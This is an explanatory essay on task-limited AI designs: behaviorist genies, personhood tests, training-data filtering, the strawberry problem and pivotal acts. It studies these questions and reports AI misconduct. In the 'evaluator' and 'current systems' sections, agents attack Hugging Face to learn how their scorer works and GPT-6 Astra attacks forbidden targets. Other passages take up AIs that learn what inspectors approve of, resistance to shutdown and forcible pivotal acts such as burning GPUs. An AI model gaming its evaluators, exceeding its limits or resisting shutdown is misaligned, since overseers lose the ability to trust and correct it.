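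The strangest-sounding aim is to keep the AI from thinking about distant superintelligences. Yudkowsky explains the danger in a list of principles for an AI that does a single task or class of tasks. The list is from a story he mentions in *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, and a reader reposted it as *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan*. Suppose the AI considers the possibility that hostile aliens foresaw its construction and put copies of it in sealed boxes. A copy gets the worst possible score unless it does its task in a way that would influence its operators as the aliens wish. If the AI believes there are 999 boxed copies for every real one, it will be 99.9 percent sure that it is in a box, and it may obey the aliens. The real AI would reason the same way, so it may obey them too. Other safeguards might prevent a disaster, but Yudkowsky prefers an AI that never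 thinks about other minds.

### Detecting models of minds

One way to build a behaviorist genie is to have it notice when a model is turning into a model of a mind and switch to an approved one. Suppose the car painter is trying to predict when a driver will come home. It starts with his usual hours, then adds his mood and his quarrel with his boss. At some point it has to recognize that it is modeling his mind and go back to the usual hours. According to Arbital, this approach could suit even an AI that modifies itself, but it requires several things that nobody has.

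It needs a test that reliably rules out personhood. *Nonperson Predicates* defines such a test, N, by the answers it may give about a program x:

- If x is a person, N(x) = 1.
- If x is not a person, N(x) = 0 or 1.

A 0 therefore proves that the program isn't a person, while a 1 proves nothing. The test may be wrong about any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a person. Three made-up tests show why this is difficult:

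| The test clears | Could it clear a person? | Is it useful? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | No, because the AI can't run any model |
| Programs no more complicated than a pocket calculator | Presumably not | Only for very simple models |
| Programs that never claim to be conscious | Yes, for example someone who is asleep | It would approve a lot, but it isn't safe |

Designers can combine several tests and run a program if any of them clears it. *Nonperson Predicates* expresses the hope that a quick test would clear the vast majority of the models an AI needs, leaving only models of actual people for more specialized tests. But every test has to be safe, since a single faulty test is enough to clear a person.

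Arbital adds that the test must cover every hypothesis the AI might consider, have no loopholes, and still pass enough programs for the AI to work. Even rare errors would matter, because the AI might try a great many models. If the test wrongly cleared one simulated person in a million, an AI that tried a billion of them would run about 1,000. A second test of this kind would have to screen the AI's subprograms and its changes to itself. Butnaru, a LessWrong commenter, pointed out that the test itself must not commit mindcrime, since running a simulation to find out whether it contains a person could already hurt that person.

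A test for personhood also doesn't prevent manipulation. An AI could use a table of how often an operator approves each kind of request to choose the wording most likely to get a yes, even though the table isn't a person. Arbital's proposal therefore also requires an approved class of human models and a reliable way to detect whenever the AI is modeling a human, including indirectly, through something that humans affect. Much of the car painter's work involves such indirect modeling, because a truck driver affects when the paint arrives and other buyers affect its price. Excluding models of alien civilizations should be easier, because nobody has seen any and they don't affect the AI's other predictions.

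### Keeping the exclusion in place

In *Epistemic exclusion*, Yudkowsky (2015) uses the title term for any limit on which parts of reality an AI may model. An exclusion is reflectively stable if the AI doesn't want to remove it, even when it can rewrite its own program. Yudkowsky wrote that nobody had investigated how to achieve this, and that an obvious difficulty was that most facts are connected to many others.

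The maximizing broom shows why an AI might want to remove an exclusion on modeling minds. Suppose it has a 0.97 chance of filling the cauldron if it knows nothing about Mickey, and a 0.99 chance if it can predict when he will try to empty it. The exclusion then lowers its expected utility by 0.02, so the broom will remove the exclusion if it can, or build a second broom without one. A satisficing broom could do the same, because its threshold wouldn't forbid it.

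### Building an AI that never had the ability

Designers could avoid some of these problems by using algorithms they understand to build an AI that cannot improve itself. They would know what kinds of models each part could form and would give the AI little ability to model humans or distant superintelligences. They would then mainly have to stop it from building human models elsewhere, such as in a program it writes.

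People could also approve each new subject before the AI studies it, allowing paint chemistry, for example, but never strategies for influencing programmers. Yudkowsky's fictional list recommends a similar approach called "domaining". The AI learns only what it needs for its task and keeps subjects apart, so it doesn't think about its operators while it designs a machine part.

Arbital warns that this takes constant vigilance, especially if the AI tries to open a new human-modeling subject every second. That would be 86,400 requests a day, and if each takes a minute to review, the project would need 180 people working eight hours a day without a break. Like Anthropic's paid testers, the reviewers would probably approve some requests they should have refused.

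### Christiano's two objections

In the comments on the Arbital entry, Christiano wrote that the idea might become relevant one day but wasn't worth thinking about while more urgent questions remained.

He objected, first, that it would be "shocking" if people accepted such a massive loss of efficacy for the sake of safety. He said they would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and either the world had become very well coordinated or a very well-coordinated group had taken it over. This looks right for commercial AI, because companies sell assistants that understand vague requests, and a behaviorist assistant would be bad at understanding them. The loss would matter less to the kind of project MIRI described in 2017, which needed an AI for only a small set of scientific and engineering jobs.

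Christiano also found it hard to imagine an AI that its developers could more or less control until it started thinking about people. He called this a "super scary bug", a sign that something was deeply wrong and would probably cause trouble in some other way. He assumed that MIRI would agree, and MIRI took a similar view of relying on limited hardware.

His second objection is a strong argument against relying on the exclusion to make a badly built AI safe, but it doesn't apply to mindcrime, because an AI could obey every order, accept every shutdown and still simulate suffering people to predict what they will do. The objection is also compatible with using ignorance as an extra protection in a system its developers believe is sound but can't be sure about.

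### The case against human models

Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of MIRI argued for that extra protection in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They noted that nearly all practical safety research relied on AI systems that learn what people want or approve of, and asked for more work on systems that don't.

The main argument for behaviorist designs is that their work is easier to check. Suppose an AI is meant to design a transit system for a new city, and its operators first test the AI on made-up cities, where its designs look good. If the AI knows a lot about transit and nothing about people, the designs probably look good because they are good. If it also models what people approve of, some may look good only because the AI has learned what inspectors like.

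As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the AI produces 100 designs, half of them good, and all the good ones pass inspection. If the AI does not model humans, perhaps 5 of the 50 bad designs also pass, so a design that passes has a 91 percent chance of being good (50 out of 55). If it does model humans, perhaps 40 of the bad ones pass, and the chance falls to 56 percent (50 out of 90), even though the inspectors are just as careful.

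Even if an AI doesn't model humans, people who keep rejecting designs and adjusting it until they like the results may eventually select a version whose mistakes they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than it would be with human models, because it acts only when people revise the system and not every time the system looks for an answer.

They also think bugs are more dangerous in an AI that knows about people. If a bug made a bounded task endless, an AI that solved puzzles forever would be less frightening than one whose goal refers to human preferences. A single wrong minus sign could make the second AI seek whatever people like least. If an AI cares about human values, others can also threaten what it cares about. And a system that models people accurately needs only a small change to start manipulating them.

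Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it isn't clear how to describe a useful task without any reference to people, since even a transit system is designed for them. An abstract puzzle, too, carries some information about its designer. Modeling humans may also be the best way to do many jobs. They conclude that developers should decide early whether to use human models, because the models should be built very well if they are a good idea and left out entirely if they are a bad one.

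A task-limited system with a behaviorist design would lose much of the benefit of asking its operator questions. A behaviorist genie could still ask which car she meant. But unlike Christiano's pseudo-genie, it couldn't predict her answers, and it would be poor at guessing which side effects she would want to hear about. Any feedback she gave it would also teach it something about her.

### STEM AI

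*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) turns the idea into a proposal for machine learning. Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings to make sure it wasn't modeling anything outside those subjects.

Hubinger points out that this isn't quite enough, because a model that considers only technical problems could still create another model that considers people. He says developers could prevent this by making sure that the trained model never runs its own search for ways to reach a goal, or that any such search is short-sighted, as in MONA. He hopes both will be easier in a model that has never had to represent an agent such as a human.

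Hubinger is fairly optimistic about what STEM AI could do, since solving purely technical problems such as protein folding and nanotechnology could bring enormous economic benefits. But of his 11 proposals, STEM AI is the only one that couldn't help with alignment research, because making an AI do what people want requires thinking about people. It might therefore produce powerful technology that makes advanced AI easier to build without making it any safer. Hubinger suggests reducing this danger by pointing the system at technologies that could help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation, though he is unsure whether that would work. This example fits poorly with a behaviorist design, since a brain emulation is about as detailed a model of a mind as anyone could make.

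### Removing facts from a model

Large language models are close to the opposite of a behaviorist genie. They learn by predicting text that people wrote, and modeling what the writers wanted, believed and felt improves those predictions. Developers can't easily train this modeling out afterward, but they can remove text from the training data beforehand, and researchers have tested how well this works for particular bodies of knowledge.

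In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep models from learning biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their stronger filter removed every document that contained at least two blocklisted terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in the final phase. A more selective version, which had a second program review the flagged documents, used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

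The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version of a test of this knowledge, and O'Brien and colleagues saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models' ignorance was also fairly durable, withstanding up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of the missing material. That was more than ten times as much as models withstood when their developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training.

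In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. After token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. After document filtering, it did about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, slightly worse in biology, and no measurably worse in other subjects. The effect grew with model size, which is encouraging because a task-directed AGI would be far larger.

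One of Rathi and Radford's results would help with the detection problem. Models that had learned almost no medicine could still tell medical text from other text nearly as well as ordinary models. The models trained with token removal were also easier to teach to refuse medical questions. Rathi and Radford think the models only had to separate familiar material from unfamiliar material. A behaviorist genie might similarly recognize a question about minds and hand it to a person, without being able to answer it.

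### From facts to people

Neither study tried to remove a model's understanding of people, which would probably be much harder. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well only for precise knowledge, which comes from a small part of the training data, and not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Other researchers had filtered out toxic text and sometimes got models that were easier to attack.

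Some knowledge about people is of that kind. Developers could plausibly keep a model from learning the names and habits of its operators, the results of persuasion research, or the details of its tests. But the general ability to guess what someone wants isn't confined to 8 percent of the documents. Novels, emails and product reviews all teach it, and so do science papers, because scientists write to convince readers. Small remnants can matter too. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2 learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English documents.

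The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* could also use the missing knowledge when a question came with a summary of the relevant research paper, and they answered such questions well. A task-directed AGI that talked to its operators or read the internet would constantly receive information about people. It could also search for more, which these small models had no means or reason to do.

Filtering therefore seems useful for hiding particular facts, but not for turning a general language model into a behaviorist genie. A better starting point would be a system that never learns from human writing. A protein-folding program already works without any model of people, and Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training in computer-generated worlds. It is unclear whether such training can produce an AI as general as a language model, and without that generality the design loses much of its purpose.

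### When the evaluator is a program

An AI might want to understand automated evaluators as well as human operators. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the attack seemed to be mainly an attempt to find out how the program that scored the test worked, rather than to steal the answers. METR also found that the agents were partly wrong about the scorer. They went to great lengths to get past a check that, as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

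A rule against modeling humans wouldn't have covered this, because the scorer was software. A behaviorist design would need to exclude models of anything that judges the AI's work. Hiding the facts wouldn't have been enough either, since these agents attacked another company partly because they didn't know how the scorer worked. Under Yudkowsky's definition of a stable exclusion, the AI must also not want to find out. Agents willing to break into a company to learn how their test is scored also fit Christiano's description of a system with something deeply wrong, regardless of what they know about people.

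## The strawberry problem

An AI that designed new technology without modeling minds would still have to aim at the right result, limit its side effects and stop. Yudkowsky's strawberry problem combines these requirements. An AI must put two strawberries, identical down to the cellular but not the molecular level, on a plate and then do nothing else. He chose this task because it involves almost none of the complexity of human wishes but, in his view, still poses nearly all the difficulties of alignment.

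### Three versions of the order

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Goal-concept identification*, had already used a strawberry to ask how an AI learns which object its user wants, but in that example any real strawberry would satisfy the request. The copying task was public by 2018, when it appeared in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on “AI: Racing Toward the Brink”* (2018), a podcast transcript. Yudkowsky explains there that the task is clearly physically possible and raises no deep moral question, but would force an AI to invent its own biotechnology. He thinks getting the strawberries onto a plate without destroying the universe would be 90 percent of the work of alignment, "if not 99%".

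Nate Soares of MIRI restated the problem in 2022 with the stricter condition that the AI must then do nothing else. In a 2023 podcast interview, Yudkowsky again used the milder condition. In this version, the AI receives one strawberry and must make a second that looks the same under an ordinary optical microscope, though perhaps not under an electron microscope, without destroying the world as a side effect.

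An AI can avoid destroying the world and still fail the requirement to do nothing else, for example by making the strawberries and then buying a few companies.

### What each part tests

Soares explains what success at each part would demonstrate. The failures in the last column are illustrations, except for the fortress, which is Yudkowsky's.

| Part of the order | What success would show | One way to fail |
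|---|---|---|
| The strawberries match cell by cell | The system is very capable | It buys two ordinary strawberries |
| The result is two strawberries on a plate | People can direct that capability at a result they chose | It uses its biotechnology to make something else |
| The system does nothing else | It is corrigible, or has a very good grasp of what people mean by inaction | It builds a fortress around the plate |

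The parts are only difficult together. A brick would pass the third one.

The AI would build the fortress for the same reason the maximizing broom adds extra buckets, which is to make success slightly more certain, in this case that the strawberries are on the plate. It could also build other superintelligences to help with the biotechnology, or prevent people from shutting it down. Yudkowsky told Harris that these dangers are only "the tip of the iceberg". He thinks the deeper problem is that existing training methods won't reliably give a sufficiently general AI any particular goal, even one about strawberries.

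### Why Soares expects systems to fail

Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains AI systems in video games and simulations to pursue goals that their operators describe in English. The systems let certain characters remove them from a game, don't strip-mine the landscape in *Minecraft*, and answer moral questions well. The company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes general enough to work well far outside its training, but its willingness to be shut down does not carry over to the new situations. Soares calls this change a "sharp left turn".

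Soares's reason is that many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system tends to become more capable in similar ways whatever it trains on. Nothing comparable pushes its goals toward the ones its developers wanted, because a system can pursue a wrong goal just as competently. Once it reasons well, it will also notice that a shutdown would interfere with its goals. Soares compares this to human evolution. Natural selection favored people who spread their genes, but when people became intelligent enough to understand this, they invented condoms instead of adopting that goal.

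In 2023, Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of catastrophe at about 5 percent, rejected the comparison between evolution and AI training. Evolution acts on the genome, which determines how a brain learns, and each generation has to learn its skills and values again. Modern people are therefore new learners in a new environment. An AI in use is the same learner that was trained, so Pope expects its behavior to change less.

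A reader of Soares's post suggested that an AI might become very good at doing science long before it becomes very good at pursuing goals coherently, even if the two have a similar logical structure. Similarly, the reader argued, matter and energy are equivalent, but the industrial revolution gave people enormous amounts of energy without enabling them to create matter in bulk. If the reader is right, a system might be able to copy strawberries before it has any strong tendency to resist shutdown.

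*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a later review of the debate, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. It attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people supervise the AI, and its conclusion is mostly pessimistic.

### What "nothing else" can mean

The AI can't literally obey the order to do nothing else, because the atoms for a strawberry have to come from somewhere, computers use electricity, and the AI may have to print DNA or build equipment.

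Rob Bensinger of MIRI reads the condition as forbidding the AI to steer the large-scale state of the world or have a large direct effect on it. People could put supplies in a room, or in a football stadium if necessary, and the AI would do the job there. Using up the supplies wouldn't violate the condition.

This reading makes the condition reasonable, but it doesn't specify when the test ends. A program the AI left behind could sit idle for ten years, and the result would look perfect until then. The reading also makes the outcome of the test depend on the AI's intent. Suppose biologists study the finished strawberries and start a new industry based on what they learn. Under Bensinger's reading, the AI passes if this was incidental and fails if it designed the strawberries to create that industry, but an observer might not be able to tell which was the case.

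MIRI's standard for success is also lower than the wording suggests. Soares follows Yudkowsky in calling an AGI "safe" if it has less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people, so an AI that copied the strawberries but wrecked the stadium would count as a success.

### A strawberry or a cup of coffee

One critic found the problem confusing because it doesn't correspond to anything people care about, and doubted that "identical on the cellular level" is a scientific concept. The critic preferred the Wozniak test, in which a simple robot enters a random home and makes coffee with the tools it finds. Observers could easily check whether anything changed outside the home. The critic argued that if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky says, the coffee task should be as hard to get right as the strawberry task.

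Bensinger replied that the strawberry task resembles, in kind and difficulty, the pivotal acts he considers most promising (see the next section). A coffee robot can be much less intelligent, and people can easily understand, supervise and check its work. A person could even put a camera on the robot and steer it by remote control.

Bensinger is right about the difficulty, because Yudkowsky's worry concerns systems that invent things their overseers don't understand, and making coffee requires no invention. But the coffee test is easier to measure, as the critic says. Researchers could run it 1,000 times and count the failures. A failed strawberry test might kill everyone, so researchers couldn't count on repeating it, and to confirm an apparent success, someone would have to compare every cell in the two strawberries. The strawberry problem is useful for thinking about what an aligned system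 would have to do, but it is a poor benchmark.

### An AI that stops

Another reader of Soares's post argued that even a well-aligned AI would fail the task. Roughly 155,000 people die every day, and an AI that cared about human life would want to help them, but it has been ordered to stand by. The strawberry problem might therefore be harder than the problem people need to solve to survive the arrival of AGI.

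The same reader thought that stopping is unnatural for a trained mind. Training a system on mazes, for example, might first teach it simple habits, such as heading for a red exit when one is near. These habits would then develop into planning, which would restart whenever a situation resembled the earlier ones. A system that had bred one puppy would presumably plan to breed another, and would realize that it had to keep running to do so. The reader expected an AGI that fills the future with dogs to be much easier to build than one that copies a single strawberry and stops.

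MIRI's supporters can accept much of this. A commenter in a later discussion explained that a corrigible AI, in Yudkowsky's sense, isn't supposed to act on human values. Acting on those values has no natural end, so an AI that did its task for their sake would be less likely to shut down afterward. On this view, the AI that rushes off to save lives fails the test, because the test is meant to show whether an AI stops once its task is done. The argument about puppies also supports Yudkowsky's pessimism, because it gives a reason to expect ordinary training to produce systems that don't stop.

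The underlying disagreement is about whether people need an AI that stops. They don't need one if they can build an AI that cares about them and can safely act on that. But if their first AGI will have flaws they haven't found, it has to be one that stops, because they will have to interrupt it. Caring about people also needn't prevent an AI from holding back, just as a surgeon who cares about every patient in the hospital doesn't walk into other operating rooms uninvited.

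### A thousand people for a hundred years

The strawberries were supposed to require an AI that could invent technology far beyond what people have. One commenter thought people could make them with an enormous amount of ordinary laboratory work, and sketched a plan:

1. Preserve the plate for several decades, since the order specifies a particular one.
2. Obtain genetically identical fertilized ovules, perhaps by crossing two parent plants that each carry matching copies of every gene.
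3. Learn to grow them into fruit away from the plant. Researchers have already grown tomato ovaries in culture, but strawberries would take a lot of new work.
4. Reduce the genome to the minimum that still makes a strawberry, and have the cells divide only when a signal such as light tells them to.
5. Grow the fruit in darkness and near-weightlessness at a constant temperature, supplying the growth hormone from outside.
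6. Fix whatever goes wrong until the process gives the same result every time, then grow two.

The commenter guessed that this would take 1,000 people about 100 years. It would be hard because researchers would have to learn millions of small facts about strawberries, not because anyone is confused about the basic approach.

Another reader doubted that the plan could work, because small differences between growing fruits get larger. If 0.1 percent of the cells differed at some stage and that share doubled with each round of cell division, the fruits would have nothing in common after ten rounds. The plan's author agreed that researchers would have to keep measuring and correcting the size, shape and position of individual cells, and expected them to discover reasons parts of the plan wouldn't work. The author also thought that Yudkowsky had something more like bioprinting in mind.

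If the plan is even roughly right, the task would take 100,000 years of human labor. Ten thousand copies of an AI, each working ten times as fast as a person, could do that much work in a year, though growing fruit and running experiments would take longer. No single copy would need to be a superintelligence, and people could check many of the steps. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* describes a similar idea as a common response to MIRI, in which people hope to get enough technology for a pivotal act without building full superintelligences. According to the post, people who give this response rarely address the arguments that superintelligence would be hard to align.

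The plan therefore changes the safety problem without removing it. The operators would have to trust 10,000 cooperating agents for a year or more, and no reviewer could follow all of their work. (Quantilizers wouldn't help much either, since hardly any plan that a person would propose today ends with two such strawberries.)

### A goal with no examples

MIRI's approach assumes that a narrow goal is easier to give an AI than the whole of human values. Pope thinks this may be backward for systems that learn from data. Developers are most successful at teaching a behavior when they have many examples of it. They have many examples of people acting on human values, following instructions and giving feedback to AI systems, but essentially none of anyone copying a strawberry.

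Pope adds that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying a strawberry. A method for producing such a mind would have to work very differently from how people acquire values, and may not exist. He doesn't want one anyway, since it could presumably produce an AI obsessed with paperclips equally well.

He would instead train a system on broad goals such as following instructions, doing scientific research and not disrupting things. People would then supervise it through many steps of largely automated research on strawberries. He compares this to poetry, where the best AI poets are general language models asked to write a poem.

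Pope's argument is strong against a single-minded strawberry copier, but the task doesn't require one, because it specifies what the AI should do without ruling out other goals. Pope's general assistant would complete the task if it copied the strawberries, cleaned up and waited for its next instruction. In that case, the narrow task would still make the system easier to check, but not easier to train. The dispute with Soares also remains, because Pope's plan works only if the assistant still avoids disrupting things, as it learned to, once it is capable enough to do the research.

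### What current systems show

Developers now build AI agents much as Pope suggested, by training a general model and then giving it a job in plain English. Some of these agents can finish very long software tasks, which is evidence that people can direct a fairly general system toward a technical result they chose. This counts against the strongest reading of what Yudkowsky told Harris, that existing methods for getting an AI to do anything at all wouldn't scale.

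Systems have a much worse record of doing nothing beyond the task. Clear instructions often work, as they did in Google DeepMind's shutdown experiments. But GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked simulated targets that its instructions had ruled out, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face were supposed to be taking a test. Before the incidents of 2026, it was easier to believe one commenter's argument that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already the kind of agent MIRI's shutdown problem was about, but that the problem hardly affected its behavior.

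These incidents don't confirm Soares's theory either. In his theory, good behavior breaks down during a "sharp left turn," when a system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training, but these agents may have learned bad habits in training. The strawberry task requires both persistence and restraint. OpenAI found these hard to combine in GPT-6.1 Astra, but a developer can face that trade-off without a sharp left turn.

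Long software tasks also lack much of what makes the strawberry task hard. Developers can usually undo a change to a program, run it again and test it automatically. An AI inventing biotechnology would work with living material, and its overseers might not understand the results well enough to write a test.

Soares said in advance that a language model's good answers to moral questions wouldn't change his mind. He admitted that his view has an "inconvenient property", which is that people who doubt it now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late. But he said he might reconsider if AI passed certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn, though he couldn't specify those levels and only hoped to recognize them. Agents that complete long technical jobs may have passed some of them, but since the levels were never specified, neither he nor his critics can say how much the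 agents' success should count.

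## Whether bounded tasks can meet the strategic need

An AI that copied the strawberries and then stopped would leave every other AI project as dangerous as before. To help with that danger, a task-limited AGI would need a task that it can finish and that makes those projects less dangerous.

### Working backward from a good future

In 2017, MIRI reasoned backward from the goal of a good long-run future to a task-based AGI. The AGI's work would end the "acute risk period", and people could then take their time over what some philosophers call a long reflection.

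The argument depends mostly on whether such work could end the danger. MIRI wrote that several plausible technologies could do so and that AGI would probably come before any of them, but it didn't name the technologies. In the comments on *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, Issa Rice guessed whole-brain emulation and intelligence enhancement and asked whether there were others, but nobody in the thread told him.

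The task has to meet three conditions. It must be bounded, people must be able to align an AI capable enough to do it, and completing it must be enough to end the danger. Tasks that meet only some of these conditions are easy to find. Proving a fixed list of theorems is bounded and safe, but it doesn't stop anyone from building an AGI. Policing every computer on Earth might end the danger, but the task would never be finished.

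### Pivotal acts

Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In arguments about early AGI, people usually use the term more narrowly, for an action that changes the strategic situation enough to end the danger that someone destroys the world with AGI.

In one of Arbital's examples, a behaviorist genie, which can't model people in detail, builds a device that scans human brains and runs them as software. Its operators upload fifty researchers and run them at 10,000 times normal speed, so each could spend almost two centuries on the alignment problem in a week. Arbital counts this as pivotal because it greatly improves the odds. But the upload alone doesn't end the danger, because the researchers might fail or another project might build a dangerous AGI first.

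Arbital also compares AI development to dealing cards until an ace appears, where a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black one is a catastrophe. A card that raised the chance of a red ace from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, while one that raised it from 50 to 51 percent would be welcome but not pivotal. The definition is strict because otherwise almost any research could be called relevant. For example, someone could argue that a paper on unemployed truck drivers might help the economy, which might improve relations between countries, which might prevent an arms race.

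Under this strict definition, small improvements don't count as pivotal even when they add up to a large one. Forty cards that each added one percentage point would raise the chance of a red ace from 50 to 90 percent, yet none of them would be pivotal. A commenter on *Pivotal acts means something specific* similarly objects that the term draws an artificial line through the range of possible actions and encourages people to look for heroic ones. The commenter argues that people mostly don't make complex systems safer through heroic actions, and that the term replaces a messy problem with a tidy one that is even harder.

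### The minimality principle

If an AGI has to perform a pivotal act, its developers should choose the least dangerous act that would end the threat. Arbital's *Minimality principle* measures an act's danger by the kind of thinking it requires from the AI, not by how alarming the act looks.

A plan to persuade every government to stop AI development would involve no frightening machinery, but the AI would have to understand and influence people extremely well. A plan to build a new kind of factory might look far more drastic but require little beyond chemistry and engineering. Under the minimality principle, the factory could be the better choice.

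The principle also applies inside the AI. According to Arbital, it is dangerous for an AI to search every field it knows for ways to reach a goal. If such searches are sometimes necessary, the developers should make them rare and visible, require permission for each one, and check the results before the AI continues. Routine work would stay within a single field. For example, the car painter could search chemical methods for a better paint without considering whether changing the law on car colors might be easier.

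### The argument that no weak act is enough

The minimality principle doesn't guarantee that people can handle the least dangerous act in S. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, argues that they can't. Yudkowsky assumes a deadline, because he expects five other projects to be able to destroy the world two years after the leading project can. On his view, an AI that is merely harmless doesn't help because it wouldn't stop those projects.

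A weak pivotal act would be one that an AI can perform while it is "passively safe", meaning too weak to do serious damage whatever its goals are. Yudkowsky argues that no such act exists:

1. If people could end the danger without a powerful AI, they could do it now.
2. They can't, because others don't want them to and are about as capable as they are.
3. They therefore need an AI that can work out things they can't.
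4. An AI like that isn't passively safe.

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all the GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that train most AI models). An AGI would design tiny machines that find and destroy them around the world. He says he wouldn't choose this act, because the machines would have to work in a complicated open environment and would be needlessly hard to align. He uses it as a mild overestimate of the power an AI would need to carry out a pivotal act. He also says that every pivotal act he knows of is politically unacceptable, so he prefers an example he can disown.

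It helps to separate two claims here. Let w be the highest capability at which an AI is harmless because it is weak, s the lowest capability that is enough for a pivotal act, and a the highest capability at which people can align an AI. Yudkowsky's numbered argument concludes that s is greater than w. MIRI's 2017 plan can survive that, since it needs only

w < s ≤ a.

The plan fails if s is also greater than a, as Yudkowsky expects on the present course. He thinks developers can't practice a pivotal act, such as burning all the GPUs, and learn from repeated failures, so an AI that learned good behavior in safe training has to keep it in a very different and dangerous situation. He also doubts that developers could give the AI only the abilities it needs, since a program that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones.

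The second claim depends on how well the safety methods in the earlier sections work, and none of them has yet worked on a system that powerful. But the numbered argument has two weaknesses. People may be unable to do a task because they lack time or workers, not because it is too hard for them. Checking all the software that runs power stations and hospitals might take millions of years of skilled labor, but many AI copies could do it even if none of them were better than a good engineer. Each copy might then be passively safe, but the group might not be, as the attack on Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents suggests. The second step also holds only if the opposition won't change its mind.

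### An act that has to be repeated

Burning all the GPUs isn't obviously a bounded task, either. The burning would end, but factories could make new chips, and people could learn to train AI on other hardware. The AGI would then have to burn those too, or destroy the factories and watch for new ones. Its job would be to keep the number of dangerous computers at zero, which fails Arbital's test for a task because, like a thermostat's job, it never ends.

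The same problem affects any act that works by force. An AI can finish destroying a particular set of machines, but the task of making sure nobody builds an AGI has no end unless people no longer want to build one or it is no longer dangerous. Uploading fifty researchers is a better candidate in this respect because the AI's part ends once the scanner works and the copies are running, and the uploaded people do the open-ended part.

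Operators could also use an AGI to gain time and then let governments take over enforcement. This would keep the AGI's task bounded, but the result would depend on the political cooperation that the act was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Critch's objections

Planning a pivotal act might be a bad idea even if the act met all three conditions. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch objects to plans in which an AGI developer uses its system to shut down all its competitors by force. His examples of force include hacking their computers, destroying their hardware, running media campaigns against them, and threatening them.

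His first concern is what such an intention does to an organization long before it has an AGI:

- It has to hire people who are willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, so other institutions won't want to work with it.
- As the team grows, its members begin to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan.
- When the team finally has a powerful system, it feels pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can defend themselves.
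- Competitors learn of the plan from departing staff and fear for their safety, so they race harder and take more risks.

Critch also disputes the reasoning behind the plan. He accepts that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe one. But he doesn't think this means the first project should stop them itself. AI companies will probably develop surprising abilities before AGI, and they can demonstrate these to influential outsiders who had doubted the danger. The outsiders can then help regulate the technology.

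Critch thinks humanity should develop ways to disable computer hardware, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, in case an AGI escapes or an irresponsible country builds one. But he objects to AGI developers planning to disable hardware themselves.

Several readers replied that this misses the main disagreement. People who favor pivotal acts mostly expect governments not to act in time. One reader pointed out that telling them the job belongs to the United Nations doesn't help if they can't persuade the United Nations to do it. They may be too pessimistic, but they aren't committing a logical fallacy.

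Two months later, Critch developed his alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*. He distinguishes a pivotal outcome from a pivotal act, because many institutions could bring about the same outcome in stages. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running rogue AI. Different states and companies would build different parts. He thinks this would cause less alarm than a single laboratory planning to do it all, though he doesn't claim it will succeed.

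In the comments, Yudkowsky asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer, and what would happen to countries that refused. He suspected that Critch's proposal sounded less frightening than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer. Another reader thought a pulse emitter would in practice be a missile and wondered what the system would do about a suspected rogue AI in China or Russia. A third commenter argued that software able to recognize rogue AI would have to be so complex that a superhuman hacker could break into it.

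These are serious problems for the immune system, but they don't answer Critch's point about who should act. A system of inspectors from many countries would also need a way to deal with a country that refused. But it would give competitors less reason to panic than a secret plan by one of them, because they would have a say in the system's rules.

### Why MIRI now seeks a halt

MIRI itself has since moved toward a process involving many governments. In its 2024 update, MIRI explains that it had long put more hope in a solution involving an aligned AGI because an international agreement would obviously be hard to enforce. It changed its mind because of slow technical progress and the public reaction to its warnings. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* calling for a worldwide moratorium was the magazine's most-visited page for a week. At a US Senate forum the same year, the majority leader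 opened by asking the guests how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was.

MIRI still considered success "very unlikely". The change makes sense if MIRI was comparing two poor options. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it once gave an AGI-based plan a 7 percent chance of success and a halt a 1 percent chance. If those estimates later became 1 and 3 percent, the outlook would be worse, but a halt would be the better plan.

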